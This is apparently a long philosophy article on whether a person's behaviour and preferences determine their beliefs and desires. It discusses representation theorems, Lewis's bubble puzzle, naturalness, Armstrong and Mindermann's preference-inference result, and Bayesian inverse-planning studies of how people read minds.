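#### Adding facts about belief

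In a 1999 book, the philosopher James Joyce supplemented the preferences in Jeffrey's theory with a relation of being more confident in one proposition than another, which he doesn't try to derive from preference. This would solve the underdetermination problem directly. If we know that the man planning the picnic is more confident of a dull day than a sunny one, then 0.3(1 + *c*) must be less than 0.4, so *c* must be less than 1/3. That excludes the second interpretation in the table. Enough comparisons of this kind, if they satisfy the right conditions, will exclude every value of *c* except 0.

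This is not a problem for Joyce's purposes, since he denied that credences reduce to preferences. But it doesn't help an interpreter trying to infer people's beliefs from their preferences, because she would already have to know how confident they were.

Richard Bradley's solution adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Such preferences fix a unique set of credences, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that any choice could reveal these preferences. If we offer someone chicken with white wine or beef with beer, he may choose the second because he likes beef, so his choice doesn't show how he ranks the two conditionals. We could ask him to choose between sentences stating the conditionals instead, but we would already have to know which of his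 words meant "if".

### Being representable and having credences

Even if a theorem did select one set of credences, it would prove only that the person chooses *as if* he had them. *Rejecting Representationalism*, a draft of a paper Meacham and Weisberg published in 2011, compares this to a cash machine, which we can represent as a tireless bank clerk even though it isn't one.

Lyle Zynda illustrated the gap in 2000 by constructing a rival to the usual representation. It replaces each credence *p* with a number *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that certainty that something is true is 10 and certainty that it is false is 1. The umbrella man's credences of 0.8 and 0.2 become 8.2 and 2.8. These numbers don't obey the laws of probability, since the values for rain and dry weather add up to 11, while the value for "rain or dry" is 10. Suppose that, instead of maximising expected utility, he multiplies the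 utility of each outcome by its *b*, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results. Taking the umbrella comes to 2.8 × (−2) + 2 = −3.6, and leaving it to 8.2 × (−10) + 10 = −72. These are nine times the original figures, so he makes the same choices. His preferences therefore don't prove that his degrees of belief are probabilities.

A realist may be able to accept this example, because *p* and *b* may be two ways of writing down one state of mind, just as inches and centimetres are two ways of giving one length. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends this view. Alan Hájek had objected that the axioms of probability define what it is for credences to be probabilities, and *b* violates them. The paper answers that those axioms apply to numerical functions, whereas credences are states of a person, which more than one such function can represent. Zynda's *b* puts every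 event in the same order as *p*, and its values combine by a rule that mirrors addition.

The two men in the rescaled umbrella table, by contrast, disagree about whether rain is likely, and no change of notation will make them agree. On the paper's version of realism, Zynda's numbers describe the same state of mind as the usual credences, while the rescaled credences describe a different one. Someone who thinks that credences only summarise preferences has to say that Zynda's numbers and the rescaled credences are both mere changes of notation.

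Another of the paper's examples involves attitudes to risk. Suppose the man's degrees of belief in rain and dry weather are 0.64 and 0.04, and he uses their square roots, 0.8 and 0.2, as weights. To value an act, he starts with its worse outcome and adds the gain from the better one, multiplied by the weight for the state that brings it. Taking the umbrella is then worth −2 + 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, and leaving it is worth −10 + 0.2 × 10 = −8. If people have attitudes to risk as well as beliefs and desires, their choices must determine three things instead of two.

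#### Meacham and Weisberg's dilemma

Meacham and Weisberg ask what justifies inferring "he has these credences" from "he chooses as if he had them". If the connection is an empirical claim, the evidence is against it. They describe people who drive an extra three miles to save ten cents a gallon and spend more on the extra petrol than they save, and others who will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. If we inferred his beliefs from his choices, we might conclude that he thinks the cockroach is dangerous, when in fact his disgust overrode his belief that it is harmless.

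One could reply that the cockroach has a very low utility for him. Meacham and Weisberg answer that if we count every impulse and bad habit as part of utility, it becomes whatever in a person's preferences his beliefs don't explain, and no longer measures what he values.

The connection might instead be a definition, so that "credence" means whatever number the theorem assigns. Then it can't be false, but it may have little to do with what we ordinarily call confidence. Many people would have no credences, because their preferences violate the theorem's conditions. Those who had them would maximise expected utility by definition, so there would be no point in advising them to do it. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man called Jones who wants nothing more than to drink the old malt whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. His behaviour would fit the preferences of a possible puritan,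 but that doesn't make it sensible for Jones.

They also suppose that Sherlock Holmes acquires all of Moriarty's credences and utilities but keeps his own preferences. A representation theorem would assign him the same credences as before. An interpretationist will ask what makes the new credences Moriarty's if Holmes still makes the same choices. The answer could lie in how beliefs are connected to perception, memory and emotion. Perhaps Holmes is now afraid of the police, and surprised when his own deductions prove correct. But if nothing of this kind changed either, it is much less clear that his beliefs have changed.

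In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest but has no preferences. Ramsey's method can't be applied to him, because it requires him to prefer something to something else. If every outcome has the same utility for him, every set of credences fits his choices equally well. Yet he seems to be confident of some things and not others. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should take degrees of belief as basic rather than analyse them in terms of preference.

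The monk is hard to describe consistently, since looking at one thing longer than another already suggests some interest in it. But he might have had desires until this morning and then lost them all, and it would be strange if he had lost his opinion about the mountain at the same moment.

### How interpretationists can reply

An interpretationist could say that where preferences don't settle a person's credences, there is no fact about what those credences are. This is reasonable for small differences. Applied to the umbrella table, though, it would mean that there is no fact about whether the man thinks rain is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and the same would be true of almost everything anybody believes. Neither Lewis nor Davidson would have accepted that.

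The better reply is that interpretation was never meant to rest on choices alone, because Lewis's principle of charity also requires us to interpret people as learning from their evidence roughly as we do. Suppose we again announce the chance of rain before each outing. If the ordinary man believes what we tell him, he takes his umbrella whenever the chance is above 1 in 6. To interpret him as the rescaled man, who would take it whenever he thought the chance was above 1 in 81, we have to say that he divides the odds we announce by sixteen every time. When we announce 50 per cent, he thinks the chance is about 6 per cent. His choices don't exclude this, but nobody learns from announcements in that way.

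Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that charity cannot help, because to apply it an interpreter must already know what evidence Karla takes herself to have and how likely she thought things were before she got it. These are among the facts that the interpreter is trying to discover. They add, citing Eriksson and Hájek, that three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would each find a different interpretation charitable.

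The first objection has force against someone who settles preferences first, then credences, and only then whether the credences are reasonable. Lewis doesn't need to follow this order. He compares complete interpretations, each of which specifies what Karla sees, what she thought beforehand and what she wants, and looks for the one that best fits all the constraints. Similarly, a crossword solver who can't be sure of any single answer may still find that only one set of answers fits the whole grid. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are right that no representation theorem guarantees that one interpretation will fit best. Lewis was confident that one would, but he had no proof. The second objection matters more when the interpreters disagree about what Karla's evidence supports. They are unlikely to disagree about whether people who hear "50 per cent" come to believe "6 per cent".

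People also do more than choose. The rescaled man thinks the chance of rain is only one in five, so he should be mildly surprised to feel the first drops, while the ordinary man should not. We don't choose surprise for its consequences, so changing the man's utilities doesn't explain it away. A complete record of someone's dispositions would include such reactions, but the record that decision theorists use leaves them out. The monk's confidence about the mountain could also show in his surprise if someone told him that he was looking at K2. None of this would persuade a critic who wanted credences defined by preferences alone, but Dennett and Lewis never required such a definition.

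Two further replies seem weaker. Lewis held elsewhere that some properties are more natural than others and so better candidates for what our words refer to, and perhaps some credences are more natural too. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson answer that neither of two probability functions is more natural in any obvious sense, and they seem right about numbers like 0.45 and 0.40. Lewis also suggests that if ties remain, we haven't yet found all the constraints. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call it foolhardy to expect a better decision theory to supply them. Its conditions on preference would have to be weak enough for everyone with beliefs to satisfy, yet strong enough to leave only one set of credences, and judging by existing theories, conditions strong enough to do the second are too strong to do the first. This is a good reason not to wait for another theorem, though the missing constraints might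 concern evidence or emotion rather than preference.

Charity and surprise work best against large rescalings. A man who gives rain a credence of 0.78, and to whom everything matters about an eighth more on wet days than on dry ones, has the same preferences as a man who gives rain 0.8 and cares equally about both kinds of day. Given most forecasts, the two credences are equally reasonable, and no one could detect a difference in how much a shower surprised each man. An interpretationist can say that there is no fact about which of the two we have met, and few people would think this leaves out anything important.

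## Whether further constraints exclude absurd interpretations

Some interpretations that fit a person's behaviour differ from the ordinary one by much more than this. Representation theorems start from a person's preferences. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start only from what a system would do after any series of inputs, and ask which goals and beliefs we could attribute to it.

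In their framework, a system receives one of a finite number of sensor values at each step and performs one of a finite number of actions. An interpreter attributes to it a goal, which is an event that may or may not happen at each step, and a belief about how its environment responds to its actions. The attribution fits if no other behaviour would make the event more likely to happen at least once in the believed environment. That environment need not resemble the real one, and the system can't perceive whether the event has happened.

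The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that every deterministic way of behaving is the single best way to pursue some goal in some believed environment. The proof works by constructing the environment. To interpret the umbrella man, whatever he is disposed to do, we say he believes that his goal has a 3/4 chance of happening at each step as long as he acts exactly as he is disposed to, and that it can never happen once he does anything else. If he acts as he is disposed to, the chance that the goal still hasn't happened after *n* steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0. If he departed from this at his third action, there would be a 1/64 chance that the goal had not happened by then, and after that it never would. On this interpretation, he takes his umbrella and scratches his ear on the way out because he thinks that doing anything else would make his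 goal less likely to happen.

Random behaviour is an exception. If a man tosses a coin to decide whether to take his umbrella, his chance of success is an average of his chances if he takes it and if he leaves it, so one of these options must be at least as good as tossing the coin. We can still interpret him by saying he believes that his goal is impossible, which makes everything he might do equally good. Limits on memory can also make random behaviour the best available. A driver who has to leave the motorway at the second exit, but can never remember whether he has already passed one, does best to turn off with a probability of 1/2 at each exit, which gives him a 1/4 chance of getting it right.

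Requiring the man to learn from experience doesn't exclude absurd interpretations. McGregor and colleagues also proved that if an attribution fits at one step, updating it almost as Bayes' rule prescribes gives one that fits at the next. (He has to update as though his goal had not yet happened, because what he does matters only if it hasn't.) In the construction above, he thinks his sensor values are random, so he learns nothing from them. After each step he still believes that he must do exactly what he is about to do.

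McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework identifies the attributions consistent with a system's behaviour but doesn't rank them. They doubt that explaining a real agent's behaviour by a belief like the umbrella man's would often be useful, and suspect that limits on what agents can remember and work out may help to explain why some attributions are better. Dennett's argument about the lectern already gave a reason to reject this interpretation of the umbrella man. We can't state what the man supposedly believes until we have a complete list of what he would do, so the interpretation never predicts anything we didn't know. To exclude it on these grounds, we have to assume that a good interpretation is much shorter than the list of behaviour it explains.

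### Wanting the opposite and always failing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that choosing the simplest interpretation that fits the behaviour doesn't work once we allow for irrationality. They wanted to know how a machine could learn what people want by observing them, and people often don't do what would get them what they want.

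They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a complete set of dispositions. The planner therefore contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The pair fits the person if *p*(*R*) matches his actual dispositions. Any reward function can be part of a pair that fits, because there is always a planner that produces the person's actual dispositions whatever reward function it is given.

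For any planner *p*, there is an opposite planner, −*p*, which treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). For example, the ordinary umbrella man assigns an expected utility of −0.4 to taking the umbrella and −8 to leaving it, so he takes it. A second man with the opposite utilities loves getting soaked, and assigns 0.4 to taking the umbrella and 8 to leaving it. If he always chooses the act with the lowest expected utility, he takes the umbrella too. He reliably defeats his own purposes, but he always does the same thing as the ordinary man.

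Several pairs therefore fit everything the man would ever do:

| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| To stay dry, and other ordinary things | Sensibly, with the usual lapses |
| The exact opposite of all these | As someone with the opposite desires would |
| Nothing | He would behave as he does whatever he wanted |
| At each moment, to do whatever he in fact does | He does what he most wants at that moment |
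| At each moment, not to do whatever he in fact does | He does what he least wants at that moment |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to a program for the ordinary interpretation turns it into one for the opposite interpretation, so the two are about equally simple. The last three interpretations are about as simple as any could be. We can calculate the man's behaviour from any pair that fits it, so no program for such a pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding only a few lines to that shortest program is enough to describe a man who wants nothing, or one who wants at each moment to do what he does.

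Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary interpretation is probably more complicated than these absurd ones, because describing people's biases takes a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's behaviour would include effects like this, but an interpretation must also identify which of them are mistakes. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

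The length of a program depends on the language we write it in, and someone could design a language in which the correct interpretation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. They also show that counting a program's running time doesn't help.

This doesn't refute Dennett, since he never proposed to choose between interpretations by simplicity alone. He tells us to begin by assuming that the man is rational, which immediately excludes the self-defeating interpretation. But the account in *Real Patterns*, where a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly, can't replace that assumption, because we compress the data equally well whether we say that the man wants to stay dry or that he longs to get soaked and always fails.

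We might also doubt whether the self-defeating man differs from the ordinary one. The state we called a longing to get soaked combines with his beliefs to make him do what will keep him dry, so by Lewis's definition it is a desire to stay dry. This seems right for someone whose every action is self-defeating, but we know it from what we mean by "desire" rather than from watching him.

Interpretations that make an agent only partly irrational are harder to exclude. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an observer presses a switch. It then presses a different button, and returns to the original one if the observer presses the switch again. Perhaps the agent prefers the original button and the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it prefers the other button and the switch frees it to do what it likes, as we might release someone from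 tiresome social obligations. Or perhaps the switch changes what the agent enjoys. None of these interpretations makes the agent generally self-defeating. We face a similar choice when interpreting someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement.

Armstrong's readers thought that obvious further assumptions would exclude the absurd interpretations. One reader had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich and not for self-harm. If people usually do what they want, that reader did not most want to be stabbed. But this assumption doesn't exclude the interpretation that a person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what he does. We could exclude that interpretation by also assuming that people's desires are simple, since it makes his desires as complicated as his behaviour. But then, as the reader who suggested this noticed, we may mistake a means for an end. If someone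 earns money for a hundred different purposes, it is simpler to say that he just wants money.

Armstrong replied that any particular absurd set of desires is easy to exclude, but there are so many others that we would have to specify most of the right answer ourselves. He and Mindermann call the assumptions we need "normative", because they concern what it is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. People mostly agree about what others want, so they must share many of these assumptions. The readers were right that we need not take the absurd interpretations seriously, but the assumptions that exclude them do not come from the behaviour.

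### Alice's poker hand

We can sometimes narrow the possible interpretations by finding out how a person reached a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. She can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and believe his confidence shows that he has the tens. She is rational on both interpretations, although she wants to win the hand on the first and lose it on the second.

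If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. But this would settle what she wants only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning stands for that chance, and the same difficulty arose with inner sentences. With a human Alice, we could watch how she plays when she knows what Bob is holding. We would then be assuming, as we ordinarily do, that she doesn't, for example, try to lose money for its own sake.

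### The bubble puzzle

In 1984 Lewis sketched an argument that behaviour and evidence would not determine what people believe, even if people are rational in the sense that their beliefs are consistent, they update them properly on their evidence, and they choose what has the highest expected utility. Williams (2016) worked out the argument in detail in *Representational Scepticism* and called it the bubble puzzle.

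In his example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. The ordinary explanation is that he believes he lives in a normal universe and wants to be rich in it. The rival explanation is that he believes things behave normally only inside a bubble around him, with nothing outside it, and wants to be rich in a world like that. On this rival explanation, he thinks a normal universe almost certainly doesn't exist, and he doesn't care what he would have in one.

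To extend this to the rest of his behaviour, we make the bubble large enough to contain everything that Karl will ever perceive or do. Every possible universe then has a twin that is the same inside the bubble and empty outside it. For each outcome that matters to him, we swap his attitudes to the two versions. Suppose the outcome is getting caught in the rain without an umbrella, which the ordinary man gives a utility of −10.

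| | Credence, if he is caught in the rain | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary man: normal universe | 0.999 | −10 |
| Ordinary man: nothing outside the bubble | 0.001 | 0 |
| Bubble believer: normal universe | 0.001 | 0 |
| Bubble believer: nothing outside the bubble | 0.999 | −10 |

Getting caught in the rain is worth −9.99 on average to both men. If we make the same exchange for every other outcome, each act has the same expected utility for both. We can't tell them apart by giving them new evidence, because anything Karl could learn would be equally true in a universe and in its empty twin. Surprise counted against the man with rescaled credences, but we can't use it to distinguish these two men, because they expect exactly the same weather.

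Lewis's sketch exchanged attitudes to one pair of worlds at a time. Williams found that this works in Jeffrey's decision theory but not in causal decision theory, which Lewis defended elsewhere. In causal decision theory, we work out what an act would bring about under each hypothesis about how the world is arranged, then weight each result by the agent's credence in that hypothesis. Exchanging attitudes to a single pair of worlds alters those weights, and in one of Williams's examples this changes the value of announcing a progressive tax from 7.8 to −45. He avoids the problem by exchanging whole hypotheses, with all their credences and utilities, as we did for Karl.

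The size of the bubble depends on what we count as perceiving and doing. For someone who spends an hour in a windowless room, the bubble might be no bigger than the room. If someone looking at the night sky sees the stars themselves, and not just points of light, the bubble has to include the stars, but it still ends somewhere. An interpretationist who accepted the result would have to say there is no fact about whether a cosmologist believes that the universe had an early history, or only that everything around her is as if it had one. This is very different from leaving it open whether someone's credence in rain is 0.78 or 0.8.

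### Lewis's natural contents

Lewis responded that some contents are better candidates than others for what people think and mean. He believed that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, compare having negative charge with a made-up property that a thing has if it is negatively charged or belongs to a spoon. The first is far more natural than the second. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are the basic ones that physics discovers, and any other property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of these. If two interpretations fit the facts about a person equally well, the one with more natural contents is better.

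Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that this rule isn't ad hoc, because Lewis already needed it to explain what makes a scientific theory simple. Suppose we have a complete theory of physics. We could invent a predicate meaning "is such that this theory is true" and state all of physics in one very short sentence. To explain why this doesn't make the theory simple, Lewis required us to compare theories only after stating them in words for natural properties. An interpretation is also a theory, so he could apply the same standard to it. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* disputes the usual account of how Lewis used naturalness here, but most later discussion concerns the view just described.

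Naturalness gives us a vocabulary in which to measure simplicity, so the length of a program no longer depends on which programming language we choose. It does not exclude the self-defeating man, because a minus sign is short in any sensible vocabulary. It works best against interpretations that add a complication to the ordinary one, such as the one on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome. Each adjusted predicate needs a longer definition that mentions the 100 miles. Naturalness probably counts against the bubble interpretation too. To specify where the bubble ends, we would have to define in physical terms how far one man's perceptions and actions ever reach, and that definition would be enormous. Williams warns, however, that the idea is hard to apply to beliefs unless they have parts like words, to which we can assign more or less natural properties.

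He also shows that naturalness could favour an absurd interpretation. Suppose that all the obvious things people say could be true even if there were only finitely many objects. We could then interpret everyone as talking about numbers, by listing which numbers "red" applies to, which numbers "tomato" applies to, and so on. This list would be extremely long, but unlike a definition of "tomato" in terms of fundamental physics, its length wouldn't depend on the structure of matter. Imagine a world that looks just like ours but in which the particles we know have smaller parts, which have smaller parts themselves, and so on through a great many levels. With enough levels, the physical definitions would be longer than the list, so naturalness would favour interpreting people there who ask for a tomato as talking about a number.

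Lewis could avoid this result by counting some larger-scale properties, such as being alive, as natural in their own right. But then he could no longer rely on physics alone to identify the perfectly natural properties. The argument is about words, but it applies equally to any theory that uses the same measure to choose between the contents of beliefs.

Many ordinary thoughts are also about things that are not very natural. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* cites Noam Chomsky's observation that we call what is in the sea "water" but refuse to call what is in a teacup "water", although the sea has far more other chemicals in it. We classify these liquids differently because we want them for different things. The paper adds that a correct interpretation has to follow the subject's interests, not the interpreter's, so if lions care about different things from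 us, we should interpret a lion by what matters to lions. This is sensible, but we then need to know something about what a creature wants before we can tell how it classifies things. An interpreter who knows neither its beliefs nor its desires can't start from naturalness alone.

### Responding to reasons

Williams later proposed a different constraint. Pautz explains that Williams's 2020 theory selects the interpretation that makes a person most rational, both structurally and substantively. A person is structurally rational to the extent that her attitudes fit together, for example if she takes the means to her ends. She is substantively rational to the extent that she believes and wants what she has reason to believe and want.

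If we interpret Sally, the early human who picks a tomato, as believing that it is mud and wanting to eat mud, her attitudes still fit together, so only substantive rationality excludes this interpretation. The same requirement excludes the man who believes, without evidence, that scratching his ear is essential to his success. It also excludes the bubble believer, who ignores the reason we have to expect that places we haven't seen are broadly like the ones we have. His desires are just as odd. Suppose Karl posts a cheque to a famine relief fund on the other side of the world. On the ordinary interpretation, he thinks that hungry people will get food and wants them to have it. On the bubble interpretation, he is almost certain that there is nobody there, yet he wants to have posted the cheque. We can make this structurally rational by assigning a high utility to having posted it, but he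 has no reason to want that.

Of the remedies so far, Williams's excludes the most interpretations but also assumes the most. It assumes that there are facts about what is a reason for what, and that we can't infer these facts from anyone's behaviour. They play the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann treat such assumptions as something an observer needs in order to infer what a person wants, whereas Williams makes responding to reasons part of what it is to have beliefs and desires.

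People don't always agree about what is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study from 1984 in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. If interpretation depends on standards that vary, there may be no fact about some of what people believe and want, such as whether someone who refuses a good bet is irrational or dislikes risk. But no culture's standards make it reasonable for Sally to see a tomato and conclude that she is looking at mud.

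Williams's view implies that nobody could secretly believe in the bubble while behaving exactly as the rest of us do. This seems acceptable. Someone who told us that there was nothing beyond the horizon, and saw no point in posting letters abroad, would still count as believing in the bubble, because the bubble interpretation would make better sense of him than the ordinary one.

Even this requirement doesn't exclude every absurd interpretation. Pautz asks what makes Sally's inner word for "plus" mean addition rather than a function that gives the same answers except for a few numbers too large for her ever to calculate with. She has no reason to think about one function rather than the other, and nothing she does with smaller numbers distinguishes them. Addition is the more natural function, so Williams may need Lewis's remedy here as well as his own. Pautz points out that it isn't obvious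 how Williams could derive a preference for natural contents from rationality in a case like this.

### Conscious experience

Pautz's main objection is that Williams's theory leaves out a source of reasons. On that theory, Sally has a reason to believe that something round is there because she is in an inner state whose biological function is to respond to round things. Pautz thinks she has this reason simply because it looks to her as though something round is there. In his view, how things look to her depends on what is going on inside her, whereas the function of her inner state depends on its connections with the outside world.

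He gives the example of a mechanism in Sally's brain, which she is unaware of, that responds only when there are exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand in front of her. When it responds, she decides to scratch her head. We could explain this by saying she believes there are exactly that many grains and wants to scratch her head whenever there are. But to her it just looks like a lot of sand, and she has no idea of the number. If the best interpretation has to fit the reasons her experience gives her, we can't attribute the belief to her. A theory based on biological function would need another reason to exclude the belief, perhaps that the mechanism isn't a form of perception.

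Experience can also give people reasons to want things. Someone in terrible pain has a reason to want it to stop, and it is hard to imagine them having no inclination to want this. On Pautz's account, this is because pain by its nature provides the reason, and desires by their nature fit a person's reasons unless the person's behaviour counts against it. This gives us another argument against the self-defeating interpretation of the umbrella man. If he feels miserable whenever he gets soaked, he has a reason to want to stay dry, and we should not say that he longs to get soaked.

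To use this constraint, however, we need to know how he feels. We would normally tell from his face or what he says, but Armstrong and Mindermann can include grimaces and complaints among the things that the self-defeating man does in spite of his desires. We have to assume that a grimace expresses misery, just as we had to assume that people generally act to get what they want. If two men behaved alike in all circumstances but only one was miserable in the rain, no observer could tell from their behaviour which one it was. Dennett therefore can't simply add experience to his account, because his only test is how well we can predict what someone does. The constraint also assumes that experiences are about things before any interpretation begins, so anyone who relies on it still has to explain how that is possible.

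Experience doesn't solve the bubble puzzle either. Williams points out that if Karl's experience gives him only how things look and feel, the bubble shrinks until it contains nothing but his own mind. We could then interpret Karl as believing that there are no tomatoes or banknotes, only experiences as of tomatoes and banknotes. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley would have avoided the problem by denying that there is anything beyond minds and their experiences for Karl to be wrong about. Pautz instead allows that the facts with which interpretation begins can include which external objects a person sees and handles, as well as how they look. We can then interpret Karl as believing in the tomatoes and banknotes around him, but his experience would be the same whether or not anything existed beyond the horizon. To say that he believes in the rest of the world, we must also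 assume that people have reason to expect unseen places to be like the ones they know.

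## How people infer beliefs and desires from actions

When we see a man pick up an umbrella, we assume he expects rain and wants to stay dry, usually before any other explanation occurs to us. Many other pairs of beliefs and desires also fit what he did, such as wanting to get soaked and believing that an umbrella will help, so we must be relying on something besides the act.

### What he has seen

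Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, starts from the fact that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. If an animal screams at an eagle, we could say that it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will make the bird fall dead. Bennett wanted a better reason to reject this explanation than its absurdity.

He answers that we can learn about some beliefs without knowing any desires, by finding out what the animal has perceived. To do this, we can investigate what was around it and what its senses respond to. We can also check the desires we attribute, because an animal's basic desires stay much the same over time, and when they change we can usually see why. If we say it was hungry an hour ago, we have to expect it to be hungry now unless it has eaten.

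Suppose black clouds are gathering as the man leaves home. If he stood at the window over breakfast, he has presumably seen them and expects rain, and we can infer from his taking the umbrella that he minds getting wet. If his blinds were down and he hasn't heard a forecast, the clouds give us no reason to think he expects rain, however obvious they are to us. We should explain his action by something he does know, such as that he is meeting a client and looks smarter with an umbrella. Bennett suggests that a two-year-old doesn't allow for such differences in belief and predicts what someone will do from that person's desires and the child's own beliefs, whereas a five-year-old uses the person's desires and beliefs.

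Adults readily allow for what an agent knows when they infer its preferences. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *POPKI*, showed 84 people animations of a block with eyes that kept approaching one of two objects. In some animations the block could see both objects, and in others a barrier hid one of them. Then, with both objects in view, the block went to the one it had not approached before. This surprised viewers if the block had known about both objects all along, but much less if it had only just discovered the second. They seem to have realised that choosing the only object you know about doesn't show that you prefer it. Similarly, a man who takes his umbrella every wet morning might prefer the raincoat in his cupboard but not know it is there.

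Knowing what someone has perceived therefore lets us start inferring their beliefs without first knowing their desires. We still have to assume, following Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs, that the man noticed the clouds and drew the usual conclusion.

### Inverse planning

People plan by working out what to do from their beliefs and desires, and an observer can reverse this process to infer the beliefs and desires behind an action. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) call this inverse planning and offer it as a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance. They point out that inferring is much harder than planning, because an observer needs strong expectations about what people are likely to think and want.

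Bayes' rule shows how to combine these expectations with the action:

P(pair | action) ∝ P(action | pair) × P(pair)

P(pair), the prior, is how probable the observer thought a belief-desire pair was before seeing the action. P(action | pair), the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the person had that pair. We multiply the two for every pair under consideration, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

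To calculate the likelihoods, Baker and his colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, do what they think best. The chance of an act is proportional to exp(*β* × its expected utility), where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For the ordinary umbrella man, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.4 and leaving it has one of −8. If *β* is 0.3, he takes it about 91 per cent of the time, and if *β* is 1, he almost never leaves it behind. If *β* is 0, he takes it half the time. A man with the opposite utilities and a *β* of −0.3 would also take it 91 per cent of the time. He is the self-defeating man again, and Baker and his colleagues exclude him by assuming that *β* is positive, which no record of behaviour can establish.

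Suppose two neighbours see the man pick up his umbrella under a dark sky. The first saw him looking out at the clouds a few minutes earlier. The second believes the man's blinds were down all morning and has always thought he carries an umbrella for show. The figures below are invented for illustration, assuming that the five pairs are the only possibilities.

| He believes and wants | Chance that he takes the umbrella | First neighbour, before and after | Second neighbour, before and after |
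|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain; to stay dry | 0.9 | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.10 → 0.22 |
| It will be dry; to look respectable | 0.9 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.30 → 0.65 |
| The umbrella is a colleague's; to return it | 0.9 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.04 |
| It will be hot and sunny; to have shade | 0.9 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| It will be dry; nothing an umbrella would help with | 0.05 | 0.329 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.07 |

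For the first neighbour, the ordinary pair scores 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. The five scores add up to about 0.62, so the pair's probability after the act is 0.54/0.62, or 0.87. She concludes that he expects rain. The second neighbour, who saw the same act, concludes that he wants to look respectable.

Taking the umbrella is evidence against only the last pair. The other four all make it equally likely that he will take it, so seeing him do so doesn't change their relative probabilities. The first neighbour thought the ordinary pair twelve times as probable as the respectable one before he touched the umbrella, and she still does. We can reach a verdict so quickly because, on a dark morning, the ordinary pair is usually much more probable than the others before the man has done anything.

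Further evidence can lead the neighbours to agree. Suppose the next morning is bright and both of them see the man read a forecast of sunshine. The chance that he takes the umbrella is now 0.05 if he only wants to stay dry, but still 0.9 if he wants to look respectable. If he takes it, the first neighbour must divide her odds on his wanting to stay dry by 18, which turns 12 to 1 in favour into 3 to 2 against. If he takes it again on a second bright morning, the odds become 27 to 1 against. This calculation relies on Bennett's point that desires are stable, since yesterday's evidence would be worthless if the man might want something different every day. Such evidence would not distinguish the man whose credences and utilities are rescaled from the ordinary man, since both do the same thing every morning.

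### Changing one's mind, and failing to

People revise their first guesses roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe told sixteen people that a mouse had learned to take a more or less direct path to a piece of cheese. The participants then watched it make four runs from different starting points. In one version, every run was direct. In the other, the mouse always went first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. The first run was the same in both versions because the direct path crossed that spot.

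After one run, viewers of both versions expected the mouse to go straight to the cheese next time. With each further run, those who saw the detours became more confident that the mouse would pass through the middle again. The simpler goal had the higher prior, but the detours would have been a strange coincidence if the mouse had wanted only the cheese.

Seeing the same evidence repeatedly doesn't always bring people to agree. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) invented a society and told one group of participants that an act called "daxing" was harmful there and another group that it was harmless. Neither group knew anything about the society's authority, which then harshly punished people for daxing on four successive days. After the four punishments, the groups' ratings of how wrong daxing was still differed by 2 points on a seven-point scale. Their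 ratings of how much the authority cared about justice had also come to differ, by about 1.7 points.

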